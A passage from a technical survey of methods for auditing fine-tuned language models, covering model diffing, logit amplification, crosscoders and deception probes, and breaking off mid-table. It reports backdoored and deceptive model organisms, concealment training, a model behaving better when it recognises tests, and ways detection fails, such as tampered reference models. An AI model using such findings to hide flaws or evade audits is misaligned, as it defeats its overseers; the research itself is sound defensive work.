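Diff Mining, from Kocher and colleagues, compares the two models' outputs instead of their activations. A logit is the score that a model gives a token v before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. After reading a context x, the two versions differ by

Δ(v, x) = logit_after(v, x) − logit_before(v, x)

The basic version of the method has four steps:

1. Take N ordinary texts, the reference corpus, and run both models on the first T tokens of each. This gives N × T contexts.
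2. In each context, compute Δ for every token in the vocabulary.
3. Keep the K tokens with the largest increases in that context.
4. Count how often each token made the top K across all contexts, and report the K tokens with the highest counts.

This invented example has three contexts, a vocabulary of five tokens and K = 2. The numbers are logit differences, and the top two in each context are in bold.

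| Context | cake | oven | river | the | blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The boat left" | **1.2** | 0.3 | **4.0** | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| "She opened the" | **0.8** | **1.5** | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| "Share prices" | **1.1** | **0.6** | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Times in the top two | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The method returns "cake" and "oven". Averaging would have ranked "river" first, because one extreme value raised its mean to 1.2, compared with 1.03 for "cake". Kocher and colleagues found that simple averages gave noisy or useless results on their models.

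Logits can reveal changes that sampled answers don't. In one model, training on false facts about baking raised the logit for "cake" in 29,862 of 30,000 contexts, by an average of 2.94. An increase of 2.94 multiplies a token's odds against an unchanged token by about 19 (e^2.94). If "cake" previously had a one-in-a-million chance of coming next in a text about share prices, its chance would now be about 19 in a million. An auditor reading sampled answers would be unlikely to notice this increase, but could easily see it by comparing the two models' logits.

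A single list can mix several subjects. To separate them, an auditor can put the logit differences in a table M, with one row per context and one column per token, and set everything outside each row's top K to zero, along with any negative values. Non-negative matrix factorisation then approximates this table as a product of two smaller ones:

M ≈ WH

Each row of H is a topic, meaning a set of tokens whose logits tend to rise together, and W records how strongly each topic applies in each context. Kocher and colleagues tried this with five topics on a model trained on false facts about baking and code comments. One topic was mostly baking terms in English and Chinese, and another was mostly about code. A third was almost entirely word fragments in capitals, which came from the headings of the training documents. The factorisation separated the two planted subjects, but an auditor would also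 have had to work out that the third topic was irrelevant.

### Defaults and comparison with the Activation Difference Lens

Kocher and colleagues recommend N = 1,000 texts, T = 30 tokens and K = 100. The results held up over a wide range of settings and got worse only with very few contexts or a very small K. This matters because an auditor can't tune the settings on a flaw nobody has found yet.

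A direct comparison of Diff Mining and the Activation Difference Lens used a small Qwen model with false beliefs about baking and varied the share of ordinary text in its training data from none to two thirds. Diff Mining found significantly more relevant tokens at every mixture, and an agent given its tokens scored higher. Diff Mining therefore still worked on diluted training data, where the earlier method had failed.

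The comparison covers one subject in one base model, and the settings were tested on the same family of models. It also used the logit-lens version of the Activation Difference Lens, although Minder and colleagues had got stronger results with Patchscope. The size of Diff Mining's lead may therefore be specific to this test. But counting plausibly explains its advantage on diluted data, since it can detect a small, consistent increase in unlikely tokens that is too weak to stand out in an average activation.

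Diff Mining needs the probabilities of many possible next tokens, but not access to a model's internals. Some companies' interfaces return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, which makes the method much harder to use. In its basic form, the method also requires both models to split text into tokens in the same way.

### A third of the 52 biases

Kocher and colleagues ran Diff Mining once over ordinary web text and found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 planted reward-model biases. "Chocolate" matches the bias about recipes, "decimal" matches the one about decimal places, and "aluminum" and "atomic" match one about quoting the atomic numbers of chemical elements. They list matches from this pass for 13 biases, a quarter of the total, and describe the list as a selection.

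They made these matches with the list of biases in front of them. "Math" counts as a match for a bias towards reassuring users that maths can be difficult, but the token identifies only the subject, not the reassurance. An auditor without the list would have to ask the model maths questions and notice that its answers were unusually comforting. "Kotlin" counts as a match for a bias against one feature of that programming language, but the token identifies only the language.

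The counts also don't separate the useful tokens from the rest. "AI" was in the top K in about 60% of contexts and "Kotlin" in 14.9%, but "poetry", which matches another bias, was at 7.3%, between "to" at 7.5% and "and" at 7.2%. "XYZ", at 10.4%, matches nothing on the list. The list has 52 biases about code, food, chemistry, languages and much else, so many common nouns could match one by chance. Matching the same list against tokens from an unrelated fine-tuned model could measure how often this happens. Chance is unlikely to explain "Kotlin", "Scala", "Perl" and "Swift" all appearing together, but it could explain a match such as "Tech".

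Changing the reference corpus changed which biases appeared. A multilingual corpus produced colour words, including "verde" and "violet", which match a bias towards mentioning colours in Spanish answers. School maths problems produced "odds" and "probability", which match the habit of writing probabilities as odds. An auditor who doesn't know about the Spanish bias has no particular reason to choose Spanish text, though running several corpora takes little compute. The Spanish bias is also one of the few that the training data described but the model was never trained to show, so the colour words may partly reflect those descriptions rather than the model's behaviour.

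Kocher and colleagues expect such tokens to give auditors a head start. This seems reasonable, because an auditor could easily follow up on "chocolate" or "decimal" with a few questions, without suspecting anything beforehand. But this test measured only whether clues were present, not whether an auditor without the list could use them to write 17 or more correct descriptions.

### Amplifying the difference

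Clues still have to be followed up with prompts. Logit-difference amplification makes the changed behaviour itself more common. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (Aranguri and McGrath, 2025) describes sampling each token from adjusted logits:

logit_amplified = logit_after + α(logit_after − logit_before)

This pushes the model further in the direction that training has already moved it. If training raised a token's probability from 0.001% to 0.01%, then α = 1 raises it to roughly 0.1%, and α = 2 to roughly 1%. Goodfire tested the method on three small or medium-sized models:

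| Behaviour | α | Ordinary sampling | Amplified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies to a question about a marriage, after training on medical advice that was 5% bad | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| Complying with a harmful request, after 5% of a reinforcement-learning run | 20 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| Producing a backdoor's phrase without its trigger | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

An auditor would need about 30,000 ordinary samples to have a 95% chance of seeing the first behaviour at least once, but only 89 amplified ones. In the second case, amplification gave an early warning. By the end of the run, the model complied once in 100 attempts without any amplification. The third result depends on the backdoor being leaky, meaning that the model sometimes produces the phrase without the trigger. The two backdoored models that Goodfire tried did so once or twice in 10,000 prompts.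 If a backdoor had no effect on the logits when its trigger was absent, the method would have nothing to amplify.

The method doesn't require anyone to specify a flaw, but these tests relied on prior knowledge of which prompts might reveal one. The marriage question came from earlier research on the same kind of misbehaviour, and the harmful request was one on which training was known to make a difference. An auditor would have to choose prompts without that knowledge and read the answers for anything odd.

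The strength α is also hard to set in advance. If it is too low, the behaviour stays rare, and if it is too high, the text becomes incoherent. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that the same α produces a different shift in each fine-tuned model, which is consistent with the range from 0.3 to 20 in the table. Kocher and colleagues add that a token may be so unlikely that the text becomes incoherent before amplification makes the token appear. Diff Mining avoids this problem because it doesn't generate text.

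Amplified rates also overstate how often a model misbehaves in normal use, and a developer deciding whether to release a model needs the true rate. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri later estimated this rate using mixtures of a model and a less safe variant. They needed about a thirtieth of the samples that ordinary testing would take.

### Keeping only the largest change in the weights

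Amplification strengthens everything that training changed, including any training to hide a flaw. Singular-value truncation tries to remove the concealment and keep the flaw. For each matrix of weights W, it takes the change from training and splits it into separate parts, ordered by size:

W_after − W_before = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one direction in the matrix's input, v, and adds to one direction in its output, u, with a strength of σ. The method adds only the largest part back to the original weights:

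W_truncated = W_before + σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ

The AuditBench models seemed well suited to this. Sheshadri and colleagues had trained them in a way that allows at most 64 parts per matrix, and *SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing* found that a single part often dominated in an example model. The stable rank, (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)/σ₁², equals 1 when there is only one part, and most values in that model were between 1 and 2. The post hypothesizes that the largest part carries the flaw and the smaller ones carry the concealment, though it acknowledges there is no strong theoretical reason for training to separate them so neatly.

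In the test, each truncated model answered 15 general prompts inviting it to confess to odd behaviour, and GPT-5 made ten guesses from the answers. GPT-5 identified the flaw in 85% to 98% of cases for document-trained models but only 18% to 38% for chat-trained ones. For chat-trained models, the post gives a figure of roughly 40% with ordinary prompting. AuditBench's agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, so some of the method's lead over AuditBench's tools may come from using GPT-5 as the investigator instead.

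The gap between document-trained and chat-trained models suggests that truncation can, at best, undo the concealment training and leave a model that confesses if it can describe its own flaw. Before that training, the document-trained models confessed far more often. The method also did badly on flaws that appear only in particular situations.

It worked much less well on the model with 52 biases. GPT-5 identified none of the biases when only one part was kept, and three out of a possible ten when two or three were kept. With three parts, its hypotheses also began to include reward models. Training had changed this model's weights in more directions, so no single part contained the flaw. An auditor who doesn't know how many flaws a model has would have to try keeping different numbers of parts.

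*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* pairs truncation with adversarial decoding, which amplifies the logit differences between a fine-tuned model and a reference to reveal tokens that normal sampling would leave out. Adversarial decoding matched truncation's performance on AuditBench without access to the weights. It also worked without the original model, by using a reference with a safety prompt instead. If that result holds more widely, it would help outside auditors, who often can't access earlier versions of a company's models.

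### The need for a clean comparison model

Detection can become much less reliable without the original model for comparison. *Watch the Weights* (2025) detects backdoors by analysing the main directions in which training changed a model's weights. When it subtracted the original weights, it caught the backdoor every time in five test models. Without the subtraction, it still caught the backdoor every time in two of the models, but in one it did no better than flagging prompts at random.

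The comparison model can be older than the immediate predecessor. Minder and colleagues compared some fine-tuned chatbots with the versions from before any chat training, so the differences also included everything the models had learned in that training. The agent did about as well as before, probably because the narrow training had left such strong traces. A subtler flaw would be harder to pick out from so many other changes.

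The reference model does have to be free of the flaw. If both models contain it, subtracting one from the other cancels it out and leaves only the effect of the training in between. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026) shows how someone could exploit this. Its test for whether someone has removed a model's ability to refuse harmful requests failed when the supposedly clean reference had been tampered with in the same way. The same thing can happen by accident when a flaw comes from the original training on web text, because the only earlier version is then an untrained network or one partway through that training. A flattery probe needs just one model, so a targeted detector of this kind could find a shared flaw that model diffing could not. None of these studies tested such a detector alongside the diffing methods.

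An auditor can also have a clean model without knowing which one it is. In *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior*, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025) gave auditors two similar models, one of which had learned a hidden harmful behaviour. With small image classifiers, auditors who received hints always identified the harmful one using adversarial attacks, which search for inputs that make a model fail. Model diffing and other techniques gave mixed results on these classifiers. With language models, auditors could audit effectively only if they had hints about where the harmful behaviour occurred.

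Even with the right reference, most changes from training are intended or harmless. When Kocher and colleagues applied Diff Mining to a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps". Adding ordinary web text to the baking models' training data often raised the logits of pornographic words, probably because web text contains them and earlier training had suppressed them. A list of differences doesn't distinguish these changes from a planted flaw.

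A difference in a real model can be even harder to classify. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* compares versions of the model from different stages of training and reports a change that nobody had planted. An internal feature for "fake or suspicious content" had become more active on tests that tempt the model to misbehave. It took further experiments to judge how much this mattered. Suppressing the feature made misbehaviour more common, so part of the model's improvement on those tests seems to have come from recognising them as tests. But even with such features suppressed, the model behaved at least about as well as earlier Claude models.

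## Sparse-feature model diffing against plain comparison of outputs

The changed feature in Claude Sonnet 4.5 was found by comparing the internal features of different versions of a model. This takes much more work than giving two models the same prompts and asking a language model how their answers differ. The extra work is worthwhile if it finds flaws that comparing answers would miss. The evidence on this is indirect, because the main studies that compare internal features did not also test having a language model compare the answers.

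### One dictionary for two models

SAEs trained separately on two models have unrelated lists of features, so an auditor can't simply check which entries appear on only one list. A crosscoder avoids this by learning a single dictionary of features for both models. The models read the same text, and an encoder combines their activations, h_A and h_B, into one sparse list of feature values, z. Separate decoders then rebuild each model's activation from it:

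z = BatchTopK(½(E_A h_A + E_B h_B))

ĥ_A = W_A z and ĥ_B = W_B z

BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a batch of tokens and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the E and W matrices to reduce |h_A − ĥ_A|² + |h_B − ĥ_B|². Each feature ends up with one direction in model A, d_A, and one in model B, d_B. Comparing their lengths shows how specific the feature is to A:

R = |d_A| / (|d_A| + |d_B|)

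If the lengths are 0.9 and 0.1, R is 0.9, so the feature matters much more in A than in B. A fully shared feature has an R of about 0.5. Features with an R near 0 or 1 are worth inspecting because they may represent something only one of the models has learned.

Some candidate differences are artefacts. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* reports that early crosscoders produced features that only seemed exclusive to the chat model, and that switching to BatchTopK fixed this. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that exclusive features tend to mix several concepts and activate on a lot of text, which makes them hard to interpret.

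Training also favours shared features, since one shared feature reduces the error for both models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) counters this with a dedicated feature crosscoder, which reserves some features for A and some for B. A reserved feature can't help rebuild the other model's activations. In an artificial test with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, this version recovered more of the exclusive concepts than two other crosscoders, but usually with more false positives.

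### Political features and a copyright refusal

Jiralerspong and Bricken applied the method to models from different developers, comparing Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a small DeepSeek model. A single comparison can return thousands of exclusive features, according to Anthropic, and most don't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The researchers selected features whose automatic labels sounded concerning, then strengthened or suppressed them while the model was writing.

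| Feature | Found only in | When strengthened | When suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Communist Party alignment | Qwen | Propaganda about Tiananmen Square | A more truthful answer instead of a refusal |
| American exceptionalism | Llama | Claims of American superiority | No notable effect |
| Copyright refusal | GPT-OSS | Refuses to give a sandwich recipe | Attempts song lyrics, mostly made up |

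The DeepSeek model had a party-alignment feature much like Qwen's.

To check that a feature was exclusive to one model, the researchers trained a linear map from that model's activations to the other's, without using the crosscoder. They steered the first model with the feature and the second with the mapped version, and a language model rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating, and every feature in the table scored 5, the maximum. This means the second model has no matching direction, though it may still represent the concept. For example, Llama can represent the Chinese Communist Party's positions without having a feature that controls whether its outputs promote them.

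The researchers also trained the Llama–Qwen crosscoder five times, varying the random starting point or the number of reserved features. The party-alignment feature appeared in all five runs and the American exceptionalism feature in four. Narrower features, such as one about Taiwan's sovereignty, appeared in only two or three runs, so an auditor who trains only one crosscoder could easily miss them.

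Jiralerspong and Bricken expected the political features from earlier research but hadn't known about the copyright refusal, which makes it their clearest discovery. Still, anyone who asked both models for song lyrics could have noticed the same difference. The American exceptionalism feature would be harder to find by comparing outputs, because Llama's ordinary answer was balanced. But the feature may not cause a flaw in normal use if suppressing it changes nothing notable.

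### Delta-Crosscoder on ten model organisms

The dedicated feature crosscoder struggled in early experiments that compared a model with its own fine-tuned version. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, designed a crosscoder for this case. It adds a term to the training loss for the change in activations:

loss_Δ = |(h_after − h_before) − (W_after − W_before) z_Δ|²

Here z_Δ is z with the shared features set to zero. Only the non-shared features can reduce this term, which pushes them to represent what fine-tuning changed. The training text also includes answers generated by each version of the model, and all of them are processed by both versions. This makes the effects of fine-tuning more common in the data.

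Kassem and colleagues tested crosscoders on ten model organisms. Six gave harmful advice, two had been trained to treat false facts as true, one hid the secret word "gold" and one had developed a preference for cats after training on number sequences. For each model, they inspected the three features most specific to the fine-tuned version. They counted a success if steering with a feature and reading the texts that most activated it linked it to the planted behaviour. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, a crosscoder with a designated set of shared features on six, and a plain crosscoder on four.

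The people judging these features knew what each model had learned. The crosscoder's training text also included the fine-tuning data by default, although Kassem and colleagues report similar results without it. To check for false alarms, they compared two identical copies of Llama. R stayed between 0.492 and 0.506 for every non-shared feature, so no feature stood out.

Delta-Crosscoder did no better than the Activation Difference Lens, an older method that needs no dictionary of features. Kassem and colleagues had a language model try to infer each model's training from Delta-Crosscoder's output, then compared its grades with the best ones published for the older method. The two methods scored about the same on harmful advice and false facts, and both got full marks on the secret word, but the older method did better on the love of cats. The comparison is rough because the older method's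 agent could question the models, while Delta-Crosscoder's grader had only fixed evidence. Still, training the dictionary took about 200 million tokens of text and did not produce better grades.

The dictionary separated effects that a single average would combine. In the harmful-advice models, one feature controlled the bad advice and another controlled refusals. Suppressing the refusal feature made the models comply with harmful requests, which an auditor would want to know even after finding the bad advice.

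### Two ways of reading the same answers

Kempf and colleagues tested SAE features against a language model that read the answers itself. Both methods started from the two models' answers to the same 1,000 user prompts, rather than from the models' activations.

The language-model method clusters Gemini 2.5 Flash's notes on the answers and turns the clusters into hypotheses. Before clustering, a program replaces the models' names with a neutral one, so that "A is wordier" and "B is wordier" fall into the same cluster. It later restores the names and drops any cluster in which less than 65% of the notes point to the same model.

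The SAE method adapts the one from *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. Its SAE belongs to a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, which acts as a reader:

1. The reader processes each prompt and answer, and the program records the highest value each feature reaches in the answer.
2. For each feature, the program compares the share of A's answers in which it is active with the share of B's.
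3. Gemini relabels the features with the largest differences and turns the labels into 40 hypotheses.

A language model therefore writes the hypotheses in both methods, and neither method has access to the internals of the models being compared. The experiment tests whether SAE features are a better way to read text, but it can't show what examining those internals would add.

### Accuracy and frequency

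Kempf and colleagues scored each hypothesis on 500 other prompts. For each prompt, a judge model saw both answers in random order and decided which one showed the behaviour more, or that neither did. It didn't know which answer the hypothesis favoured. If the judge's choice agreed with the hypothesis c times and contradicted it w times out of n prompts, then

frequency = (c + w)/n

accuracy = c/(c + w)

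Random guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%. The first test used a small Qwen model that had learned to give harmful advice from training on risky financial tips. These were three of the hypotheses about it:

| Method | The fine-tuned model … | Accuracy | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% |
| SAE | gives counter-intuitive or potentially harmful advice, often with too much confidence | 96.5% | 17.2% |
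| Language model | gives much shorter answers | 94.2% | 82.6% |

A frequency of 3.4% is 17 prompts out of 500. Most everyday requests give a model little opportunity to offer dangerous advice, so the judge usually chose neither answer. When it did choose, it picked the fine-tuned model all 17 times, for an accuracy of 100%. This figure is uncertain because there are so few cases. A hypothesis with a true accuracy of 84% would get 17 out of 17 about 5% of the time. The SAE's hypothesis probably applied more often because its wording also covers milder kinds of bad advice.

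Low frequency doesn't make a flaw unimportant, but some scoring rules treat it that way. Earlier work used a score that, in Kempf and colleagues' terms, amounts to

combined score = frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

This gives 0.034 for harmful advice and 0.73 for shorter answers, so the harmless difference scores more than 20 times higher. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* used a similar measure when it reported that SAEs found bigger differences than language models did. That result may be partly because the measure favours common behaviours. The paper also found that generating hypotheses with language models alone cost two to eight times as much as with SAEs, a comparison that doesn't depend on the measure.

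Kempf and colleagues also had three language models rate how interesting each hypothesis was, from 1 to 5. The plain statement about harmful advice averaged 2.67, while an SAE hypothesis that the model uses more connecting words, such as "as" and "or", in sentences encouraging harmful actions averaged 4.33. Most auditors would find the plain statement more useful, so the ratings are a poor guide to which method is better for safety work.

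Overall, the two methods had similar accuracy and frequency. Only the language-model method detected that the fine-tuned Qwen's answers were much shorter (68 tokens on average, down from 496) and that it invented more facts. The SAE method found that the model promoted aggressive business growth. Both methods found the harmful advice from the answers alone. Delta-Crosscoder found it in similar models using those models' activations.

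### A difference that nobody planted

Kempf and colleagues also compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a stable release and a later preview. Both methods found that the preview used more tables, a change Google had not documented. A direct count confirmed this, with tables in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's. The language-model method described tables that organise information, while the SAE method described more pipe and hyphen characters, which form tables in plain text.

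Average accuracy on differences between real releases was 63% for the language-model method and 72% for the SAE method, compared with over 87% for both on the planted flaws. A preference for tables is not a flaw, so this case shows only that the methods can find an undocumented change.

An auditor who compares answers can also choose the prompts. The agent in Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* writes its own prompts, sends them to both models and tests its hypotheses over up to ten rounds. It found that Gemini 3 Flash kept naming the heroes of its stories "Elias Thorne". It also found that Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines when it refused requests about weapons, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only when the user mentioned self-harm. On subtle planted changes, such as answers about 10% longer than usual, the agent almost always did better than a near-identical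 agent that could question only one model, so having a second model to compare helped even without sparse features.

### An assumption that rarely reached the answers

Both of Kempf and colleagues' methods failed to detect that a version of Google's Gemma 2 9B had been trained to assume that the user is a woman. They did detect real side effects of the training, including shorter answers, repetition and invented facts.

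To find out why, Kempf and colleagues had a language model pick out the prompts most likely to reveal the assumption. Only 57 of the 1,000 were suitable. They sampled 200 answers to each from both versions of the model. Fewer than 7% of the answers assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the versions. A larger set of 513 suitable prompts gave the same result, so there was almost nothing in the answers for either method to find.

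The model did show the assumption when asked what to wear to a wedding. An auditor who already suspected this flaw could therefore have exposed it with a simple targeted test, which is an advantage of naming a flaw in advance. Kempf and colleagues did not try a trained detector, so the case doesn't show how well one would work.

Google DeepMind's agent could have asked about weddings too, but it also missed the assumption in this model. The agent instead reported terser answers, less formatting and fewer reminders that the model is an AI. The researchers attribute this to the model organism's side effects, which are easier to notice than the planted behaviour. This is a fair criticism of the test, but ordinary training also has side effects, and they could hide a subtle flaw in the same way.

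Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals might have revealed the assumption. This is plausible, but the crosscoder studies didn't test it. Delta-Crosscoder's ten model organisms include the secret-word model from the same project as the gender model, but not the gender model itself.

### Comparing one model with a panel

Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, compare a new model with several others at once. They train a single sparse dictionary, the atlas, on four models from different developers. To audit a fifth, they run all five on the same text and fit a matrix D that rebuilds the fifth model's activation, h, from the atlas's feature values, z. The remainder is

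r = h − Dz

Here r is the part of the activation that the other models' features can't account for. An SAE trained on r gives the auditor a list of features to inspect. As in a comparison of two models, a flaw that all the models share would probably not show up.

Wu and Che planted three objectives in a Mistral model and a Qwen model: promoting a made-up dessert brand, defending an ancient theory of planetary motion and advocating belief in the Flying Spaghetti Monster. With their method, a feature for the planted objective ranked first in every run. On Mistral, the best such feature ranked 12th on average with an ordinary SAE and 9th with a two-model crosscoder. They did not train these two alternatives on Qwen.

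The ranking relied on knowing the objective. Wu and Che wrote prompts that elicited it and similar prompts that didn't, then ranked features by how much more active they were on the eliciting prompts. The models expressed the objective in every answer to those prompts, so anyone who read a few answers would have learned about the dessert. The SAE on r was also trained on these conversations, while the two rivals' features came from 400 million tokens, far more text than the conversations contain. This difference may explain part of the gap. The results on the three objectives therefore show that the method can isolate a feature behind a known behaviour, but not that it can find a flaw nobody suspects.

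The atlas also produced a result in the ordinary Qwen model, where nobody had planted anything. The remainder contained features about emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest and putting law and order ahead of individual rights. Suppressing these features lowered the model's refusal rate on a set of political prompts from 100% to 64%. But Wu and Che had chosen politics as the topic beforehand, and a refusal rate of 100% is easy to see without looking at features.

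### Causes, rare combinations and missed flaws

Features let an auditor intervene in the model. Someone who only reads answers can report that Qwen avoids the subject of Tiananmen Square, but an auditor with the right feature can also suppress the refusal and see what the model would otherwise have written. This helps with testing a hypothesis, but it doesn't make features more useful for coming up with one.

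The best evidence that features help to suggest hypotheses comes from training data. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* searched 10,000 training examples for Tulu 3, an open model, for features in prompts that tend to occur with particular features in answers. Prompts containing maths and lists tended to have answers with a "hope" feature, which led the researchers to the phrase "I hope it is correct". A language model searching the same data for such links missed this one. Tulu 3 had learned to add the phrase to certain maths answers, and sometimes to answers about code. This habit is harmless, but a dangerous one could depend on an equally odd combination. An SAE checks every text for the same thousands of concepts, so a program can count combinations that a language model might overlook.

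Accuracy and frequency are measured only on the hypotheses a method proposes, so they don't measure how many flaws it missed. Planting a flaw only partly solves this, because it gives researchers one known difference to look for, and the training usually changes other things too. On the Gemma model, the hypotheses from both methods had an average accuracy above 87%, but both methods missed the planted flaw.

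## Probes for deception and evaluation awareness on unfamiliar cases

The studies that compared two models did not test a trained detector on the same flaws. Researchers have tested such detectors most thoroughly on deception. Most of these tests use a new kind of lie within this familiar class of flaw, so they should be among the easier cases for a targeted detector.

### What a deception probe learns from

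Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe a common recipe for a deception probe, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025:

1. Take a simple factual statement, such as one about blue whales, and insert it as the model's answer.
2. Put an instruction before it to pretend to be an honest person. Make a second copy with an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive person.
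3. Record the activations on the statement, leaving out the last five tokens so that the probe can't judge whether the statement turns out to be true.
4. Train a linear probe to tell which instruction came first.

The answer is the same in both copies, so the probe can't rely on its wording. But it can rely on anything else the two instructions change, and neither copy contains a lie that the model chose to tell. Natarajan and colleagues found that the resulting probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer from a model told to play a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. They suggest that the probe may have reacted to the model telling the truth when its role called for a lie.

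This probe had an average AUC of 0.689 on ten deception datasets. Probes trained on part of the dataset they were tested on reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore contain enough information to separate lies from honest answers, although such probes can also rely on patterns specific to their dataset.

### Sixteen kinds of deception

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Google's Gemma 2 9B to find out which choices matter. The choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUC. The layer explained 2.7%, the set of factual statements 2.5%, and the choice of tokens 0.6%. They then wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, including white lies, bluffs and forgery.

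| Probe | How they chose it | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| General honest–deceptive pair | Wording from earlier work | 0.689 |
| Best single probe | Best average on small labelled samples from three datasets | 0.721 |
| Best specific probe for each dataset | Best score on that dataset | 0.797 |

A single better probe gained 0.032, and a matched probe for each dataset gained 0.108. The larger gain is an upper limit found with hindsight, because the researchers ran every specific probe on each dataset and reported the best score. An auditor looking for an unfamiliar kind of lie has no labelled examples for choosing the best probe. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also exaggerates the gain. If 16 equally good probes had independent measurement errors with a standard deviation of 0.02, the top-scoring probe would look about 0.035 better than it was.

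Part of the gain is probably real. Natarajan and colleagues found that the probe that did best on half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. They also generated test data for each of the 16 kinds of deception, so they knew in advance which probe should do best. The matching probe outperformed the general one in 12 cases and ranked in the top three in 8. Many of the probes did well on several of the same kinds, which suggests that they partly detect a common signal.

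Natarajan and colleagues therefore advise organisations to decide which kind of deception worries them most and build probes for it. In their tests, a probe for lying under pressure raised the AUC on one dataset of such lies from 0.374 to 0.697. Zhang and colleagues' study of agent records also supports a narrow target. When they broadened the target from false claims to include concealment and evasive answers, the detection rate fell from 56.8% to 35.9% at the same threshold.

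This advice suits a known threat, but someone has to name the kind of deception first. An auditor could run all 16 probes instead. If each had a 1% false-alarm rate and their errors were independent, together they would flag about 15% of honest answers. The real figure would be lower because the probes overlap, but the overlap also means extra probes add less coverage.

### Lies told in character

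Role-play is a hard case for these probes because a model can state falsehoods that fit its character. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models, half of them given in the role of one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In the first test, false answers followed a character prompt and true answers followed an ordinary assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the prompt. In the second test, true and false answers followed the same character prompt.

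They tested eight earlier probes. The table shows the AUC of four of them, and of a new probe, on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Probe's training data | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Truth breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and deceptive instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Follow-up question, "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
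| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The last column tests whether a probe confuses honesty with obedience. A typical question is to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the two possible answers are "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting instruction, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. Every earlier probe scored below chance except one, which was also the only one to score far below chance on the first test. In most training data, honest answers are also obedient, so a probe can fit the data without separating the two.

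The new probe's training data include questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer. Von Klinski and colleagues designed the training to remove that correlation, so the probe's perfect score in the last column is unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 on the characters is better evidence, and it stayed above 0.9 on two Gemma models. But other correlates probably remain. On one of those models, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on this test and two similar ones, but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt.

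The two studies also differ on whether a deception probe should flag role-play. Von Klinski and colleagues count a claim the model makes while playing a flat-earther as a lie, because it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. Natarajan and colleagues treat flags on harmless role-play as false alarms. Some of the low scores in the table may therefore come from probes that worked as their designers intended.

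### Why a probe can score below chance

An AUC far below 0.5 means a probe separates the cases well but ranks them backwards. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reproduces this with a simple game. The prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite.

If a probe trains only on conversations with allies, the true value and the expected answer are always the same, so the labels can't determine which of the two it learns. With rivals, the two are always opposite. The same scores therefore give

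AUC for the expected answer = 1 − AUC for the truth

Jayabahu trained a Gemma model until it lied to every rival in the test. The probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUC of 0.006 for the truth, and therefore 0.994 for the expected answer. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 for the truth, so the model still represented the truth despite the first probe's low score.

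Reversing the first probe would also have worked, but an auditor would need labelled lies to know to reverse it. Two other models gave rivals the same answer whatever the secret value, and in those models the probes trained on allies didn't reverse. The game is also much simpler than real deception. The secret value is written in the prompt, so the successful probe may simply have found a copy of it.

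### New kinds of lie and a possible repair

*Beyond Liars' Bench* found similar reversals with more realistic lies. Its probes were trained on outright fabrications from one dataset and tested on four other kinds of lie by Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. The last column gives the AUC of a probe trained on half of the test set itself, using activations from a follow-up question about deception.

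| Kind of lie | Probe at an early layer | Probe at a later layer | Trained on the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself, such as being human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
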